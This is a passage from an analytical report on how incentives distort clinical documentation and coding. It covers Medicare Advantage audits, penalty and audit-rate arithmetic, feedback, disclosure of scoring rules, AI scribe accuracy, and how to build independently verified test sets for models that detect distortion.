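| Humana in Louisiana | Diagnoses at high risk of miscoding | 218 of 240 (91%) |
| Strokes nationwide, 2020 | Stroke on a doctor's record but on no hospital record | 97 of 97 (100%) |

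The first audit, HHS OIG's *Medicare Advantage Compliance Audit of Diagnosis Codes*, is the closest to the worked example. It covered 200 people and 1,525 items, each a group of related diagnoses that Medicare pays for. The items are not independent draws, because each person had seven or eight on average. The auditors also found 15 items that Humana should have submitted but had not, which they would have missed if they had looked only for excess. They lowered their estimate of net overpayments from $263.1 million in the draft to at least $197.7 million after Humana supplied more evidence. Humana disputed both the findings and the method.

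The second audit, HHS OIG's *Medicare Advantage Compliance Audit of Specific Diagnosis Codes*, is a sensible way to find overpayments, but its 91 percent is not an estimate of the error rate for all of the plan's records. A similar caution applies to Medicare's own audits. Crowell & Moring's *CMS Releases PY 2020 RADV Audit Methods and Instructions* explains that for 2020 payments, Medicare draws its samples from the quarter of eligible members whose risk scores its models predict will fall most on audit. The smallest samples have 35 people. If 5 of the 35 had an unsupported diagnosis, the true rate in the group sampled could plausibly be from 6 to 29 percent.

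### Remedies and the evidence for them

| Remedy | Evidence so far |
|---|---|
| Random audits against the event | Field experiment with pollution auditors, as part of a larger reform |
| Scores used for feedback and not for pay | Before-and-after study in primary care, with no comparison with pay |
| Human and automated assessment together | Experiments on how people describe themselves, not on professional records |
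| Changing or withholding the criteria | Field experiment with phone users, plus theory |
| No payment for the volume of documentation | National reform of doctors' fees, with early results only |
| Scoring notes against recordings | Tests of AI-written notes, not of how doctors respond |
| Storing the circumstances of each record | Argued for, not tested |

### Making false entries unprofitable

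Suppose a false entry brings in a gain G. The chance that anyone audits the record is *a*, and the chance that the audit exposes the falsehood is *d*. A writer who is caught repays G and also pays a penalty F. A false entry loses money on average when

a × d × (G + F) > G

The table gives the smallest penalty that removes the profit from a false entry worth $1,000.

| Records audited | False entries that an audit exposes | Penalty on top of repayment |
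|---|---|---|
| 2% | 80% | $61,500 |
| 10% | 80% | $11,500 |
| 50% | 80% | $1,500 |
| 100% | 80% | $250 |
| Any share | 0% | No penalty is enough |

If the only consequence is repayment, F is zero, and false entries stay profitable unless audits catch every one. The last row describes an audit that compares the bill with a false chart. Checking the chart against the actual event raises *d*, whereas a higher penalty does not help if the audit never finds anything.

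Large penalties also fall on honest writers. If the penalty is $62,500, and auditors check 2 percent of records and wrongly reject 5 percent of the true entries they check, a truthful entry costs its writer about $63 on average. A small clinic worried about losing $62,500 at once might stop recording true diagnoses that are hard to prove.

Extrapolation avoids some of this by applying the error rate in a sample to all the payments. In an example from Groom Law Group's *Court Rules That CMS Cannot Extrapolate Medicare Advantage Risk Adjustment Audit Results*, a plan receives $1 billion and 5 percent of its sampled items fail, so it repays $50 million. If the plan had 100,000 members and repaid only the errors found among 200 of them, it would return about $100,000 and keep $49.9 million. With extrapolation, auditing a small sample affects the plan's finances almost as much as auditing everyone.

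The 2025 ruling in that case struck down the rule that allowed extrapolation, and Medicare appealed. In the summer before the ruling, Medicare had expanded its audits from a few contracts to every eligible one. Healthcare Dive reported in early 2026 that the audits had produced no significant recoveries for any payment year after 2007. In November 2026, Medicare proposed further changes to the audits, which it estimates could recover about $9 billion per payment year. The proposal is open for comment until January 19, 2027 (EconoTimes, 2026, *CMS Adds Medicare Advantage Audit Changes to Sweeping Healthcare Proposal*). It would also require private plans to report providers they suspect of fraud (Vaidya, 2026, *CMS proposes sweeping reforms to curb healthcare fraud*), which could raise the chance of detection without more audits.

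Auditors also need an incentive to report truthfully. In the Gujarat experiment, Duflo and colleagues randomly chose half of 473 factories for a new system. Each of these factories had to use a randomly assigned auditor, a central fund paid the auditors a flat fee, and an independent agency checked the readings at some randomly chosen factories. These auditors reported more truthfully than those under the old system. This is the best experimental evidence for checking records against the event, although the changes were introduced together and the checks may account for only part of the improvement. A hospital that hires its own coding auditor has the same conflict of interest as the factories had under the old system.

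### Feedback without pay

The five-hour model suggests why a score might do less harm when used only as advice. If no money depends on the score, *b* is close to zero, and the writer has little reason to move time from substance to surface work. A doctor may still want to look good to a manager, so *b* does not reach zero.

Schwartz and colleagues tested feedback on the clinicians their actors visited. After two visits, each clinician received a report comparing what they had done with what they had written, followed by a coaching call with a physician. The participating insurer could not see individual results, and the practices kept the actors' visits out of billing and quality scores. After feedback, the clinicians performed 56 percent of the expected tasks, up from 46 percent. Proper advice on quitting smoking rose from 24 to 58 percent.

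False entries fell only from 18 to 16 percent. The decline was statistically reliable overall, but the study's model compares false entries with correct ones, so the result can improve simply because clinicians do more of what they write down. The decline was not reliable for any single topic, such as diabetes or depression. The actors' visits also had no control group, and the clinicians had volunteered. The study is therefore better evidence that feedback based on recordings improves care than that it makes notes more truthful. It also did not test what happens when money depends on the same score.

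### Software and people together

Human review can weaken the incentive to write for software. In Goergen and colleagues' experiments, people who expected a human to make the final decision changed their self-descriptions less than those who expected AI alone to make it. Medicare says it will use AI to support the coders who audit private plans, but that a person will make every decision that could lead to an overpayment finding.

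Reviewers who check only the records that software flags can't tell how many false records it missed. Suppose the software flags 500 of 10,000 records, and reviewers find that 200 of these are false. They then check a random sample of 200 of the 9,500 unflagged records and find 4 false ones, or 2 percent. That suggests the software missed about 190 false records, almost as many as it caught. With only 4 cases the estimate is rough, and the number could be anywhere from about 75 to 480.

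If false records become more common among the randomly sampled records that the software did not flag, while the software reports fewer problems, writers have probably learned to avoid the flags. Reviewers should judge each record before seeing whether the software flagged it, since the flag may influence them.

### Hiding or changing the criteria

Writers may waste less effort on satisfying a grader if they do not know what it counts. Björkegren, Blumenstock and Knight measured this in Kenya with an app that recorded how people used their phones (*Training Machine Learning to Anticipate Manipulation*, 2023). In some weeks, people could earn up to 1,000 shillings if the app guessed from their calls and texts that they had a particular trait, such as a high income. Some of them saw the formula, such as 5 shillings for every 10 calls, and could move sliders to see how their behavior would affect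 the payment. Others knew only which trait the app was guessing.

Disclosing the formula made an ordinary scoring rule's predictions 17 percent worse on average. The researchers also paid people small, randomly chosen amounts for particular behaviors, such as sending texts in the evening, to learn how easily people could change each one. They then built a second kind of rule that accounted for these responses. Disclosing that rule made its predictions only 6 percent worse. Much of the harm from disclosure therefore came from scoring behaviors that people could easily change.

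Stock phrases in hospital records take almost no effort to add, like evening texts in the Kenyan phone study. A grader could give more weight to a lab result or to whether the next doctor had to ask for missing information. Nobody has tested such a rule on working doctors the way the Kenyan study tested one on phone users.

The Kenyan result probably overstates how well secrecy would work in a hospital. *Manipulation-Robust Prediction* (2026), a later version of the study, explains in its appendix that nobody received a hidden rule after seeing the open rule for the same trait. Doctors compare scores and change jobs, and software vendors serve many hospitals, so what one doctor learns soon reaches others.

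In theory, secrecy can make a grader less accurate, because people's responses to a wrong guess about the rule are harder to anticipate than their responses to the real one. In *Strategic Classification in the Dark*, Ghalme, Nair and colleagues (2021) define the "price of opacity" as the extra prediction error from hiding a rule designed to account for gaming, and identify conditions under which hiding it adds error. *Should Decision-Makers Reveal Classifiers in Online Strategic Classification?* (2025) studies people who respond to an average of past rules because they can't see the current one. In that setting, hiding the rule weakens the best guarantee on how many mistakes the decision-maker will make.

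Secrecy is also unfair to writers with fewer resources. A large hospital can buy software trained on thousands of denied claims, while a small clinic has to guess why claims are denied. A doctor who receives a low score cannot challenge it without knowing the reason. One compromise is to publish what a good record should contain and how to appeal, but not the exact weights or the cases chosen for audit. Another is to change the grader regularly, but Pearson's experience with essay templates suggests that each change works for only a while. Frequent changes also make scores harder to compare over time.

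### Paying for less text

Removing the reward for padding notes is simpler than policing the padding, but notes did not become meaningfully shorter in the first months after Medicare's 2021 reform of office visit payment. Such a change may prevent new padding but leave in place old templates, which employers may have to delete.

Medicare could do something similar with diagnoses. In January 2026 the government proposed to stop paying private plans extra for diagnoses not linked to any care. That would end the reward for searching old charts, though a plan could still arrange a visit at which someone mentions the old condition.

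### Scoring the note against the visit

A grader with a recording can check whether the note matches what the doctor and patient said. *Clinical AI Scribes in primary care* applied this check to AI-written notes. Actors performed eight consultations averaging about seven minutes, and seven scribe products wrote notes from the same recordings. The researchers compared each note by hand with a human-checked transcript and counted omissions, inventions and errors.

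Such checks are still uncommon outside the laboratory. *Real-World Evidence Synthesis of Digital Scribes*, a review of AI scribes in everyday use, found that only one of six studies explicitly set out to test accuracy. Software could do the comparison cheaply, though it would need to use the fact-by-fact check that helped the graders in Fox and colleagues' study notice omissions.

Recording visits intrudes considerably on privacy. Patients may say less about drugs, sex or violence if they know that a manager could replay the visit. Doctors may object too. In the ward-round study, only the investigators could watch the videos, and they removed identifying details from the transcripts. A hospital could go further by keeping a small random sample of recordings for a few weeks and deleting the rest. A hospital that uses an ambient scribe already has recordings, but a patient who agreed to let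 software draft a note has not necessarily agreed to let the hospital use the recording to grade the doctor.

### What to store with each record

Developers who receive only the text cannot tell which parts someone wrote to score well. Five pieces of information would help them find out.

| Field | Example | Use |
|---|---|---|
| Grader in force | A rule that counts and ranks diagnoses | Shows which features the writer had a reason to add |
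| Grader version | Version 3, introduced on March 1 | Separates changes in the software from changes in writing |
| Dates | Visit on March 4, note signed on March 5, diagnosis added on March 20 | Reveals additions made after a billing query |
| Payment stake | The diagnosis raised the payment from $5,691 to $8,505 | Allows comparison of paid and unpaid diagnoses |
| AI drafting | A scribe drafted the note and the doctor changed two sentences | Separates the software's wording from the doctor's |

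The first field should also say whether writers could see their scores, because a grader they have never heard of cannot change how they write. "No grader" and "unknown" need separate entries, or a developer may take missing information to mean that there was no grader. For older data, researchers can often work out the payment rule from the date, because Medicare publishes its rules, but they usually can't tell whether AI drafted the text.

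With these fields, a developer can test a model on different groups of records separately. If the model agrees with the codes much more often when a diagnosis raised the payment, it may have learned billing habits. The developer can also train one model on records from before a grader was introduced and another on later records, then compare them on cases with known answers. The developer cannot tell from the fields which records are false. Using the fields as inputs could also teach a model to predict more illness when a diagnosis would raise the payment.

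### An independently checked test set

A test set for detecting distortion is useful only if its answers come from a source other than the records being checked. *Using ChatGPT-4 to Create Structured Medical Notes From Audio Recordings* shows on a small scale how to build one. Trained actors played patients in 14 visits based on written case descriptions. Two clinical experts then used the transcripts and descriptions to list the key facts each note should contain, without influence from anyone's bill or quality score.

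Staged visits leave out much of the complexity of real practice, so a larger test set should also include real patients. The developer draws cases at random before seeing any scores. Two clinicians then decide the correct answer for each case from recordings, test results and the patient's later course, without seeing the billed codes or any model's output. They store the evidence for each answer and mark cases as uncertain when they cannot agree, because forcing an answer would add errors to the reference answers.

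With 400 cases, the accuracy estimate for a model that is right 90 percent of the time will have a margin of error of about 3 percentage points. Rare conditions need more cases. If 4 percent of women on a maternity ward have anemia, 400 random charts will include only about 16 of them. The developer can add extra women whose charts suggest anemia, as long as the dataset states how likely each chart was to be chosen, because those figures are needed to work out how the model would perform on an ordinary ward.

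The checked cases used for testing must stay out of training data, and developers should not test their models on them after every small change, since repeated testing lets them tune a model to the answers. Staff who write the records should not know which cases are in the test set, or they may take more care over those. Adding newly checked cases each year, while keeping some old ones, would show whether a model has become worse or the records have changed again.
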